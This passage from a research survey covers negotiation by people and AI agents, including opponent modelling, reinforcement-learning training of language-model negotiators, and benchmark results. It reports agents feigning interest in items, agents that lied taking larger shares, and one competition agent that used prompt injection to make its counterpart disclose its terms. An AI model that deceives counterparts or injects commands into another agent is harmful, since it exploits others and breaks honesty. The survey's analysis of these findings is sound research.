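Simultaneous offers also let the other side work out a party's priorities, even if the party never states them. Suppose the candidate presents both 70-point packages from the table and says they are equally good. The employer can see that the candidate would trade three-sevenths of the remote-work range for the whole salary range, so remote work matters 7/3 times as much as salary. The employer can then work out the candidate's weights, 70 for remote work and 30 for salary, which is all it needs to tell the precise lie described earlier.

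### Caring about the other side and thinking about it

De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon (2000) pooled 28 studies in *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation*. Negotiators who cared about both sides' results did more problem-solving and reached higher combined outcomes than selfish negotiators, but only when resistance to yielding was high or unknown. Considerate negotiators who give way easily can end the conflict by conceding, so they have less need to look for a trade.

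Galinsky and colleagues tested concern and understanding separately in their eight-issue exercise with 146 MBA students. Before the talks, they told some recruiters to imagine what the candidate was thinking and others to imagine what it would feel like to be the candidate. A control group considered only its own role.

| Recruiter's instruction | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Pairs reaching the 13,200 maximum |
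|---|---|---|---|
| Consider own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 12% |
| Imagine the candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 22% |
| Imagine the candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 40% |

When recruiters were told to think about the candidate's point of view, the two sides' combined score was 1,189 points higher than the control group's, and both sides shared the increase. When recruiters imagined the candidate's feelings instead, the candidate gained, while the recruiters scored slightly lower than the control group, though that drop could have been chance. The combined scores under the two instructions were not reliably different, and the clearer difference was in how the points were divided. A party can imagine the other side's thoughts without disclosing anything, and an agent's designer can add the instruction in one sentence.

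### Options that are not in the table

Galinsky and colleagues also ran a negotiation over the sale of a gas station that no trade among listed terms could solve. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so a deal on price alone was impossible. But the seller wanted money for a sailing trip and a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers to run the station, so they could agree on a lower price and a promise of future work.

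In the first study, 24 of 35 pairs of MBA students found a deal of this sort, and pairs who scored higher on a questionnaire about seeing other people's viewpoints were more likely to succeed. The second study had 76 pairs and gave instructions only to the buyers. When buyers were told to try to understand the seller's thoughts, interests and purposes, 76% of pairs succeeded, compared with 54% when buyers were told to think about the seller's feelings and 39% in the control group. Only the difference between 76% and 39% was statistically significant. The first instruction also mentioned interests, so part of its effect may have come from telling buyers what to look for.

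Asking why is the natural way to get this information, and it helps find unlisted options. A buyer who asks only how much the seller values the price will never hear about the sailing trip. The buyer risks little by asking why, but an honest answer is risky for the seller because it reveals that the seller needs the money and has no job to return to.

Once the reasons are known, parties can enlarge the set of possible contracts in several ways. *Achieving Integrative Agreements* (Pruitt, 1983) lists increasing the available resources and repaying a concession "in some unrelated coin". Parties can also write a contingent contract, whose terms depend on a future event. Suppose a candidate sees a 90% chance of meeting a sales target and the employer sees a 40% chance. If the employer offers a $10,000 bonus for meeting the target, the candidate expects to receive $9,000 on average and the employer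 expects to pay $4,000. If the candidate also accepts $6,000 less in salary, the candidate expects to gain $3,000 and the employer $2,000. A contingent contract can thus turn a disagreement about the future into a new option. But both parties take on risk, and the contract must depend on an event that both can verify. Experiments with standard payoff tables don't show how well people write such contracts, because the tables fix the points for each outcome and participants have nothing to forecast.

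The gas-station exercise comes closer to testing invention than a payoff table does, but its designers still wrote the solution into the two sets of instructions. Pairs had to discover that the seller's need matched the buyer's, but they didn't have to think of a need or remedy that the designers had missed. *Dyad integrative behavior and negotiation outcomes*, a study of 134 pairs of MBA students, measured how creative and practical their agreements were and found that integrative behaviour predicted both. Measuring agreements this way can capture the creativity of an unexpected idea, but not how much the idea is worth to each party.

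In a payoff-table experiment, a recruiter who asks why the bonus is worth 4,000 points may get an invented reason or none, since the experimenter assigned the number. Agreeing to end office days early would usually earn neither side anything, because the tables have no row for it. Participants can also see in the tables exactly what they want, but Yao and colleagues point out that negotiators outside the laboratory don't always recognise their own priorities. An agent has to help its principal work these out before it can propose trades based on them.

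## Algorithms and training methods for finding trades

An agent that has its principal's priorities as numbers also needs some idea of the other side's priorities to find a trade, but the other side has good reason to hide them. For more than twenty years, programmers have written explicit rules for estimating those hidden priorities. More recently, researchers have trained language models by rewarding good deals and letting the models work out how to reach them.

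### Counting what the other side gives up

Negotiators often give way first on what matters least to them. Frequency-based opponent modelling relies on this habit. A simple version has four steps:

1. Give every issue the same weight.
2. Compare each new offer with the one before. Add a fixed bonus, say 0.1, to the weight of every issue that stayed the same, then rescale the weights so that they total 1.
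3. Count how often the other side has offered each option, and divide by the count for the most frequent option on that issue.
4. List packages that are worth about the same to the agent's own principal. Score each one by multiplying the weights by the option scores and adding up, then propose the package with the highest score.

The last step is the trade-off strategy developed in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 2002). The agent keeps its principal's point total constant and looks for the package that the other side should like best.

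Suppose the agent represents the candidate in the job offer. Salary moves in steps of 10% of the gap between the employer's figure and the candidate's demand, and remote work moves in whole days, from zero to five. Each remote day adds 14 points to the candidate's score and takes 6 from the employer's, while each salary step adds 3 and takes 7. The employer opens with its own salary figure and no remote days, then offers one remote day, then two. Meanwhile, the agent lowers its target from about 85 points to 80 and then 70.

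| Employer's latest offer | Estimated weights (salary/attendance) | Packages the agent considers | Score from counts | Score from closeness | Employer's true points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own salary, no remote days | 50/50 | Salary 50%, 5 days | 0 | 0.25 | 35 |
| | | Salary 100%, 4 days | 0 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Own salary, 1 remote day | 55/45 | Salary 30%, 5 days | 0 | 0.47 | 49 |
| | | Salary 80%, 4 days | 0 | 0.29 | 20 |
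| Own salary, 2 remote days | 59/41 | Salary 0%, 5 days | 0.59 | 0.75 | 70 |
| | | Salary 50%, 4 days | 0 | 0.54 | 41 |
| | | Salary 100%, 3 days | 0 | 0.33 | 12 |

In the first two rounds, the counts don't help, because every package the agent wants includes terms the employer has never offered and so scores zero. By the third offer, they point to the logrolled deal, fully remote work at the employer's salary. Counts suit issues such as the choice of city, where the options have no natural order. For salaries and days, the agent can measure how close a package is to the other side's latest offer. *Using Similarity Criteria to Make Negotiation Trade-Offs*, an earlier paper on the method, does this with fuzzy similarity, a number for how alike two things are. The table uses a simple version, which divides the gap between the two terms on each issue by the issue's whole range and subtracts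 the result from 1.

Choosing by closeness gives the better package even in the first round, before the agent has learned anything. With this candidate's weights, the agent should ask for remote work first whenever the employer puts more than 30 of its 100 points on salary, and the agent's starting guess is 50. Learning would matter more with an employer that put 10 points on salary and 90 on attendance. That employer would hold firm on attendance and raise its salary offer, and each time the agent would lower its estimate of the salary weight by a factor of 1.1. The estimate would take six changes to drop below 30, and the talks might be over by then. A bonus of 0.5 would cut this to two changes, but a single stray offer could then move a weight from 50 to 67.

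Counting changes also ignores their size. Suppose the employer gives up 3 points on each issue with every offer. Salary moves by about 4% of its range each time and remote work by 10%, a strong hint that salary matters more to the employer. But both issues change every time, so the estimated weights stay at 50/50.

### Weighing possible priorities

*Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) describes an agent that considers many sets of preferences the other side might have, covering both how important each issue is and which options the other side likes. After each offer from the other side, the agent raises the probability of the preferences that best explain it. This requires assumptions about what preferences can look like and how a rational party makes offers.

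A small version with two possible employers shows the arithmetic. One puts 70 points on salary and 30 on attendance, the other has the weights reversed, and the agent starts by thinking them equally likely. It assumes that any employer opens at 100 points and gives up about 5 with each new offer, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10. The second and third offers should therefore be worth about 95 and 90 to the employer. With one and then two remote days at the employer's salary, they are worth 94 and 88 to the first type and 86 and 72 to the second. The first type is the better explanation, by a factor of

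exp( [(9² + 18²) − (1² + 2²)] / (2 × 10²) ) = exp(2) ≈ 7.4,

so its probability rises from 50% to 88%.

This method can use the size of a change. If the employer gives up 3 points on each issue with every offer, the probability of the first type rises only to 56% after two changes, but counting changes would give no evidence about the type at all.

The assumption about concessions can also mislead the agent. An employer of the second type might be in a hurry, guess that the candidate wants remote work, and give up 14 points at a time. It would make the same three offers, and the agent would be 88% sure of the wrong answer. In *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, Chang and Fujita argue that strong assumptions about how an opponent concedes stop most existing methods for learning preferences from working across many kinds of opponents.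 They build a more general assumption into a Bayesian model.

### How accurate the estimate has to be

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition gave researchers a common way to test negotiating agents, which bargain over several issues. Because the organisers fix the utility functions in advance, researchers can judge an opponent model by comparing its estimates with the true preferences, or by comparing the deals that agents reach with and without it. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2016) surveys these models and recommends which measure to use for each kind.

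The two measures can give different results. In the job offer, counting gives the employer a salary weight of 59 when the true figure is 70, but this poor estimate leads to the same proposal as the true weight would. The agent has to rank the two issues correctly by the ratio of its own weight to the other side's, which takes one comparison. With ten issues there are 45 pairs to put in order, so a rough estimate is more likely to get some of them wrong. Errors on issues with nearly equal ratios matter little, though, because trading one for the other gains little.

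Fixed utility functions also remove two problems that an agent faces outside a competition. An entrant doesn't have to find out what its principal wants, and it can't gain by proposing a term that the organisers left out.

### Training on whole conversations

The methods above learn from offers, but people also reveal their priorities in what they say. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced the Deal or No Deal task to study offers and conversation together. Two negotiators discuss how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, and the whole pile is worth 10 points to each negotiator. The researchers collected thousands of conversations between people and trained neural networks to produce both the messages and the final choice of items. The agents sometimes feigned interest in items of no value to them, an early case of misrepresentation by negotiating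 agents.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used the same task and five others to train language models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Negotiation is hard to train this way because the reward comes only at the end. Asking what the other side wants earns no immediate reward, though it may lead to a better deal three messages later. The usual solution is to play out the rest of the conversation with a simulated partner during training, but a realistic one is hard to build.

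Their method, IterPO, works from records of finished conversations:

1. Let the current agent negotiate, and keep the transcripts. Each round had 400, from 100 scenarios that the agent played four times each.
2. Label every message the agent sent with the reward that eventually followed, reduced by 10% for each turn of delay.
3. Train a second model to predict that label from the conversation so far and a possible next message.
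4. Have the agent write eight possible replies at each point in the transcripts, score them with the second model, and adjust the agent so that it favours the replies that score above the group's average.
5. Send the new agent out to negotiate and start again.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the new agent does at least as well as the old one over whole conversations if its replies are at least as good on average at every point, judged by what the old agent would have gone on to earn after them. The guarantee weakens when the second model's predictions are wrong, so each round collects new transcripts.

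Both negotiators were copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, but only one was trained. Jiang and colleagues tested the trained copy on 100 new scenarios for each task. The scores below are average rewards after the reduction for delay, and the tasks use different scales.

| Task | Before training | After IterPO |
|---|---|---|
| Selling an item on Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.99 |
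| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Job interview, five issues | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Project agreement, five issues | 0.48 | 0.65 |

IterPO beat every other training method tested on every task except camping supplies. A version that rewarded only the current message scored 0.58 on Deal or No Deal and 0.28 on the job interview, which suggests that crediting early messages for later results helps when a negotiation covers several issues. Part of the improvement comes from reaching deals faster, since a deal that takes five more turns loses 41% of its reward, but the deals themselves also got better on all six tasks. These figures come from the best of four training rounds. On the project agreement, the agent from the final round scored only 0.51, barely above where it started.

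### Three books, a hat and two balls

In one Deal or No Deal scenario, the trained agent valued three books and two balls at 2 points each and one hat at 0. Its partner valued the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at 0.

| Division | Agent | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything, if the items could be cut | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Books to the agent, hat and both balls to the partner | 6 | 10 | 16 |
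| Books and one ball to the agent, hat and one ball to the partner | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Books and both balls to the agent, hat to the partner | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Everything to the agent | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All three divisions that total 16 are Pareto-efficient. The balls are worth the same to both sides, so moving one from one side to the other doesn't change the total. Giving each side one ball is also even-handed, so the parties don't have to choose between efficiency and equality.

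Before training, the partner said that it wanted the hat most and the books least, and the agent said that the hat was worth nothing to it. This was all the information they needed, but the partner then proposed to take the three books and leave the agent the hat and both balls, which would have given the partner nothing and the agent 4 points. The models spent the rest of the conversation recalculating scores and never agreed. After training, when its partner made a similar statement, the agent immediately proposed the 8–8 division, and the partner accepted.

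Before training, then, the agent failed more at bookkeeping than at learning priorities. The wider pattern in the transcripts is consistent with this. Jiang and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, code 300 matched pairs of conversations from before and after training. On Deal or No Deal, the agent traded one type of item for another in 80% of conversations after training, up from 72%, and used what its partner had said in 91%, up from 83%. It revealed its item values less often, in 57% of conversations instead of 71%. In the job interview, it gave way on the issue the worker cared about in 80% of conversations, up from 52%. The agent learned to logroll and to keep its values private from a reward for its own points, without being told to do either.

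Agents trained this way can still miss much better deals, as they did in the project agreement. In every scenario, both parties most wanted the same option on each of the five issues, so one deal gave both of them the maximum of 100 points. A trained agent that reached that deal on the fifth turn would have scored 1.31, but it averaged 0.65. Each agent was told in its instructions that the other party's preferences were probably opposed to its own, which in effect gave it the fixed-pie belief that Thompson and Hastie found in people.

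### What the reward pays for

The IterPO reward counts only the agent's own points. In the example with the hat, an agent that takes the books and both balls earns 10 points whether or not it gives the partner the hat, which is worth 6 points to the partner and nothing to the agent. The agent has a reason to give up the hat only because the partner can refuse the deal. Training against a partner that accepts almost anything would teach an agent to take everything, including items worth nothing to it.

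The reward in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* leaves even less room for joint gains, because the parties bargain over a single price. If a car's owner would accept $4,000 and a buyer would pay $6,000, a sale at $5,500 gives the seller 75% of the $2,000 gain and the buyer 25%. The shares always add to 100%, so the parties can create value only by making a sale that would otherwise have failed. The agent's reward is its own share, plus up to 1.5 points for writing valid commands and making consistent offers.

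The researchers trained two versions of another Alibaba model, Qwen3, in two stages. First the models imitated negotiations that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. Then they learned by reinforcement, bargaining with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the reward. Imitation made the larger model a hard bargainer. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, it closed only 49% of the sales that could have benefited both sides, down from 97% before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99%, but the model's share of the gain returned to its original level of about 40%.

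*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* attributes this reversal to the reward, which is zero both for accepting a loss and for walking away, even when every possible price would leave one side with a loss. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer refusing a losing deal. This explanation fits the larger model as a seller, which earned more by closing nearly every sale at a modest share of the gain, but not the smaller model as a buyer. After imitation, the smaller model closed about 70% of the worthwhile sales and took 41% of the gain, or 0.28 points per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, its share was 20%, so it would have earned at most 0.20 points even if it had closed every sale. It had become worse at the part of the reward that measures the deal. The points for valid commands and consistent offers may have outweighed that part, or the training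 may have gone badly.

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tried to measure what buyers want besides a low price. Their MERIT score adds three parts:

MERIT = 1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio.

Consumer surplus is how far the price fell below the most the buyer would pay, as a share of the gap between that limit and the seller's cost. Negotiation power is how far the price fell from the seller's first asking price, as a share of the gap between that asking price and the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio measures how closely the description of the product the buyer got matches that of the product it wanted. Oh and colleagues weighted the three measures in a combined score by asking 180 people to compare pairs of negotiations. The combined score predicted these people's choices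 better than profit did, at 0.80 against 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Oh and colleagues mostly used the MERIT score as advice in the prompt. The buyer's agent estimates the seller's cost during the talks and calculates each possible deal's score. With this prompt, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b raised its MERIT score from 0.99 to 1.41 in markets with several products, and its deal rate from 65% to 87%. The deal rate is the more convincing result because the agents were instructed to pursue the same score used to evaluate them. Training the model on conversations that people had preferred also raised the deal rate to 93%.

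MERIT reflects a buyer's interests better than price alone, because a buyer who wanted a particular camera may not be happy with a cheaper one. But it still favours the buyer over the seller. Suppose the buyer would pay $500, the seller's cost is $400 and the first asking price is $550. At $450, consumer surplus is 0.5 and negotiation power is 0.67. At $400, both are 1, the best possible score, and the seller earns nothing. A higher asking price also raises the score for the same deal. If the seller had opened at $700, the buyer's negotiation power at $450 would have been 0.83, even though the buyer paid the same price.

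| Method | What the agent earns points for | How this can still produce a joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| IterPO | Its own points, fewer for each turn of delay | The other side can refuse, so the agent may offer what it values less |
| Bilateral trade training | Its own share of the gain, valid commands, consistent offers | The agent may close a sale that would otherwise have failed |
| MERIT | A low price, a large fall from the asking price, the right product | The buyer may find a product that suits it better |

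A designer who can see both sides' payoff tables could remove some of the waste without making the agent less loyal. The reward could be the agent's own points plus a tenth of its partner's. In the example with the hat, taking everything would earn 10, giving the partner the hat would earn 10.6, and giving it a ball as well would earn only 8.8. The agent would therefore give away the hat, which is worthless to it, and keep both balls. This method is harder to use with real customers, because the designer has no table of their values and they may have reason to misreport them.

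### Why the list of issues stays fixed

None of these methods would propose office days that end early. An agent that counts offers can't count a term nobody has offered, and a Bayesian agent estimates weights only for issues its programmer has named. Language models could suggest the idea, since they write ordinary sentences, but their training gives them little reason to. In the IterPO job interview, a valid agreement has five terms: salary, weekly holiday, workplace, company and position. A recruiter that also agreed to shorter office days would earn nothing for that clause, however much the worker valued it.

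The command that the bilateral trade agents use to make an offer includes a field for a side offer, but their reward depends only on the price. A seller could therefore promise free delivery to get a higher price without losing points for the cost of delivering. This kind of training could teach an agent to make generous promises without teaching it to judge whether they are worth making.

The camping task gives the agents reasons for their priorities. It draws on negotiations in which people explained what they wanted and why. One person wanted water because they got dehydrated easily. A neighbour with a water filter could meet that need without giving up any bottles. The agents can discuss such a solution, but the agreement can cover only packages of food, water and firewood, and each agent's score depends on how many of each it receives.

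Researchers fix the list of options because training needs a score for every conversation, and a payoff table provides one automatically. A new option has no score until someone assigns it a value. The principal could do that for one or two proposals, but a single round of IterPO produces 400 conversations, each of which might contain several. To reward agents for inventing options on that scale, researchers would need a model of the principal's interests that could score options the principal had never considered, and training would push the agent toward options that the model overvalued.

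## How much joint value language model agents reach in simulations

Researchers have also used payoff tables to compare off-the-shelf language models not trained to bargain with each other and with business students. A model that leads on one measure can finish near the bottom on another.

### Three ways to score a negotiation

The deal rate is the proportion of negotiations that end in agreement. A party's surplus from an agreement is how much more the contract is worth to it than its BATNA, u_i(x) − b_i. The joint value, P, is the sum of the surpluses, and a party's share is its surplus divided by P. To compare scenarios with different payoffs, researchers can divide P by P*, the highest joint value any contract in the scenario could produce.

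In the job offer, if walking away is worth 0 points to each side, P* is the 140 points that the parties get by logrolling.

| Outcome | Candidate | Employer | P/P* | Candidate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues down the middle | 50 | 50 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Candidate gets both its demands | 100 | 0 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Candidate's salary, full office attendance | 30 | 30 | 0.43 | 50% |
| Employer's salary, fully remote work | 70 | 70 | 1.00 | 50% |
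| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Office days that end early, employer's salary | 65 | 95 | 1.14 | 41% |

The first two rows have the same score, though only the even split leaves room for a joint gain. The score also depends on the BATNAs. If each BATNA were worth 40 points, the even split would capture 20 of a possible 60 points of surplus and score 0.33. A score of 0.80 in one scenario therefore can't be compared directly with 0.80 in another. No benchmark would record the 1.14 in the last row, because designers calculate P* from the terms they have listed.

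Failed talks produce no joint value, so the average over all negotiations is the deal rate multiplied by the average over deals. An agent that closes 60% of its negotiations with an average joint value of 0.95 per deal averages 0.57 overall, and one that closes 90% with an average of 0.80 averages 0.72. Researchers who average only over deals would rank the first agent higher.

### Two copies of a model against two students

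In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured all three quantities. They adapted scenarios from negotiation courses at an American business school and collected more than 25,000 transcripts of agents bargaining. Two agents, each with a private utility function and BATNA, exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds. If they agree, each writes down the terms in a fixed format, so a program can check that the versions match and calculate the payoffs.

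Zhu and colleagues screened 326 models with two basic tests. In the first, no price could meet both the buyer's and the seller's requirements for a site, so the right result was no deal. Of the 232 models that ran reliably, 83 reached an agreement anyway at least once in six attempts. In the second, two copies of a model had to complete a job negotiation in all six attempts, with matching terms and a result above both BATNAs. Only 20 of the remaining 149 models passed. After removing unstable models and near-duplicates and adding some newer models, the researchers had 13. Their results describe this selected group, and a model picked at random would probably do worse.

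The main test of joint value used the same job negotiation, SnyderMed. A recruiter and a candidate bargain over salary, bonuses, start date, location, job assignment and benefits. Their interests conflict on some of these and agree on others. At the end of a negotiation course, 23 pairs of students averaged a P/P* of 0.874. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 20 times.

Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.960, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 0.953 and xAI's Grok 4 0.943, all reliably better than the students. Six of the 13 models did reliably worse, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.800 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.754. The standard deviation of Opus 4.5's results works out to about 0.03, compared with 0.085 for the student pairs, so it seems to have left roughly the same amount of joint value unclaimed almost every time.

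The comparison with people isn't quite even, since two copies of one model may interpret each other more easily than two strangers do. The human sample was also small, with 23 pairs from one business school. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Their makers have all released newer models since, so the scores show what models from around the end of 2025 could do.

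### Adding a tracker and a planner

Zhu and colleagues also ran every model with two extra steps before each message, both hidden from the other side. One step, a tracker, lists the current offers, the best package the other side has proposed so far and any limits the other side seems to have. It also rates how much the other side cares about each issue, high if the other side keeps resisting and low if it gives way easily. Frequency-based opponent models use the same pattern of resistance and concession. The other step, a planner, sets a goal for the round and drafts an offer. Its instructions tell the model to open ambitiously, to trade away issues that matter little to it and a lot to the other side, and to resist packages worse than the best the other side has already offered.

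With both steps, no model did reliably worse than the students. Opus 4.5's average rose from 0.800 to 0.903, while GPT-5's, which had little room to improve, went from 0.960 to 0.970. But these averages cover only runs in which both agents recorded the same agreement. The last column below counts the remaining runs as zero.

| Model | Joint value per deal, without → with both steps | Recorded deals in 20 runs | Joint value per run |
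|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 → 0.970 | 19 → 19 | 0.91 → 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 → 0.903 | 19 → 20 | 0.76 → 0.90 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 → 0.962 | 19 → 15 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 → 0.895 | 18 → 16 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 → 0.860 | 20 → 12 | 0.75 → 0.52 |

Opus 4.5 improved on both measures, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made better deals but fewer of them. A score of zero is too harsh if the agents agreed and wrote the terms down differently. However, with the extra steps, Grok 3 also closed fewer negotiations against other models (87% instead of 93%), so it probably lost some real agreements.

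To separate the effects of the two steps, the researchers ran 12 of the models with the tracker alone. The tracker reliably raised joint value for three of them, while the tracker and planner together did so for six. Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing from the tracker alone, which suggests that it already knew, or could easily have worked out, what the other side wanted but failed to act on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in contrast, gained reliably from the tracker alone, and adding the planner reduced that gain. Nobody ran the planner alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

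The extra text can also make agents worse at arithmetic. When Sonnet 4.5 negotiated several issues against other models, it calculated payoffs correctly 80% of the time without the steps and 57% with them. An agent can still find a good trade by ranking the issues correctly, without adding up the points. Grok 3 calculated its payoffs correctly only about 15% of the time in those negotiations, yet reached 0.962 in SnyderMed. But an agent needs the totals to know when to refuse a deal. GPT-4.1 calculated its payoffs correctly about 5% of the time, and with the extra steps it accepted less than its own BATNA in about 10% of its multi-issue deals.

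### A bigger share of less

When different models negotiated with each other, Zhu and colleagues ranked them by the share of the joint value each took, adjusting for each model's role and for who spoke first. Opus 4.5, which had done poorly against a copy of itself, came first in the multi-issue scenarios. It took 58.9% on average, compared with 55.7% for GPT-5, although the leading models were too close for their exact order to mean much. When the only issue was the price of a repair job or similar service, GPT-5 took 63.1% and Opus 4.5 only 44.7%.

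A hard bargainer may well score high against other models and low against a copy of itself. An agent that reveals little and concedes slowly gets a larger share from a more obliging counterpart. When it meets a copy of itself, neither learns much about the other, and they may use up their six rounds before finding the best trades. The average share between copies is 50% whatever they do, so only the joint value reveals this loss. Opus 4.5's results fit this explanation, though the experiment doesn't establish it. With the tracker and planner, its joint value rose by 0.103 and its multi-issue share against other models fell to 50.8%.

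A principal could end up with less by choosing the agent that takes the larger share. As an illustration that combines results from different scenarios, 58.9% of a joint value of 0.800 is 0.471, while half of 0.960 is 0.480. A principal might also object to how an agent gets a large share, since agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to take slightly more.

One of the multi-issue scenarios calls for a contingent contract. An inventor who expects regulatory approval licenses an invention to a firm that doubts approval will come, in exchange for a payment now and a bonus if it does. The bonus is already on the list of terms, so the agents only have to decide its size.

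GPT-5 also negotiated against students. In a sale of a small property, where price was the only issue, it took 60.3% of the surplus. In a multi-issue job negotiation, students who had just been coached on such problems took 53.8% and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures, too, measure only how the parties divided the value they found.

### Warm prompts and dominant prompts

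An agent's instructions can matter as well as its model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, wrote prompts for agents that all used the same model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini. The agents met in about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

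The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). They then compared these ratings with the results, first across all negotiations and then across only those that ended in a deal.

| Prompts rated higher for | Deal rate | Joint value in multi-issue talks | The agent's own points in multi-issue talks |
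|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Higher | Higher over all talks, no reliable difference among deals | Higher over all talks, lower among deals |
| Dominance | No reliable difference | Lower among deals | Higher among deals |

Warm agents created more value because they reached a deal more often. Their deals were worth no more to the two sides combined than other agents' deals, and the warm agents themselves got less from each one. If a warm agent closed 80% of its negotiations for 50 points each and a cold agent closed 60% for 60 points each, the warm agent would average 40 points per negotiation and the cold agent 36, counting failed negotiations as zero.

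Dominant agents, by contrast, took more from each deal, but their deals produced less joint value. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth or dominance at random, though, and people who write friendly prompts may also write better ones in other respects. The results also come from one small model, which may respond to tone differently from a larger one.

The prompt with the best overall score told its agent to prepare before talking by working out its goals, how much each term mattered, its walk-away price and what the other side might want, and then comparing several strategies. The agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the competition. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed, so creating value and claiming it don't always conflict. Counterparts also rated their experience with it highly.

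The agent that claimed the most value used a different trick, called prompt injection. Its messages contained commands that the other model followed as if they had come from its own principal, and the other agent revealed the terms it was prepared to offer. Counterparts rated this agent among the worst 4%. Its success is little evidence of bargaining skill and would disappear against a model that ignored the commands. But a ranking based on share alone can reward an agent for exploiting a security flaw in the other side's software.

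### More parties, more vetoes

Each additional party in a negotiation can refuse a deal. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) introduced a game that later researchers have built on. Six parties, such as a developer, a funder and an environmental group, negotiate five issues in a project like an airport, with 720 possible packages. Each party has secret scores and a minimum it will accept. A package succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the developer and the funder, and only about 55 packages do.

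GPT-4, the best model tested, succeeded in 81% of games with its best prompt, which asked each agent to infer the others' preferences, choose a deal and plan its next moves. Without the instruction to infer preferences, success fell to 60%. When the prompt also asked GPT-4 to recalculate its score for each earlier offer, success fell to 45%. Under the best prompt, the developer proposed a workable package at some point in every game, but in 19% of games it ended on a different one that failed. The success rate measures how often the agents reached a deal, so a package that barely meets five parties' minimums counts as much as one that everybody likes. Only 33% of games ended in a package acceptable to all six parties.

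In another version of the game, one party secretly wants the talks to fail. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, asked whether agents could learn to work around such a saboteur when the same five parties played 20 games in a row. A package needed four votes to pass. Every game had at least one package that beat the BATNAs of all four honest parties, so they could always agree without the saboteur. But if one of them held out for more, it and the saboteur could block the deal.

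After each game, each agent gave every other agent a trust score between 0 and 1 and carried the scores into the next game. The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but this alone didn't help. In groups with one hard bargainer, Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement 45.5% of the time without trust scores and between 35.5% and 45.0% with them, depending on how it calculated them. When the researchers also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes, agreement rose to between 58.0% and 68.5%. Replaying the games with the unguided agents' scores and the added explanation raised agreement by 17 to 31 percentage points. The same explanation with every score fixed at 0.5 made little difference, so the agents needed both informative scores and advice on how to use them. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less, even though its best trust scores were more accurate.

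Like the warm agents in the competition, these agents gained value by agreeing more often, not by reaching better deals. With Grok 4.1 Fast's best method, each honest party's average surplus rose from 5.87 to 8.52 points, counting failed games as zero. Dividing by the deal rates shows that the average surplus per deal fell from 12.9 points to 12.4.

A high deal rate can also include many bad deals. With its reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games without any trust scores, but Sarker and colleagues counted 67.8% as invalid because a party had accepted less than its BATNA. They focused on Grok and Gemini partly for this reason.

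Private information can't explain every missed agreement. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, showed the proposer everyone's payoffs. Three copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group and tried to get the best payoff for it. One asked for a plan, another chose the only plan to go to a vote, and all three had to approve it. In one game the choices were these:

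| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Total gain over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 56 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 29 |
| Fallback if the vote fails | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The proposer offered the plan that gave it 77 points, the requesting party vetoed it, and everyone got the fallback. The proposer could have got 57 points from a compromise that helped all three parties. It could have worked this out from the table alone by predicting how a party facing a loss would vote.

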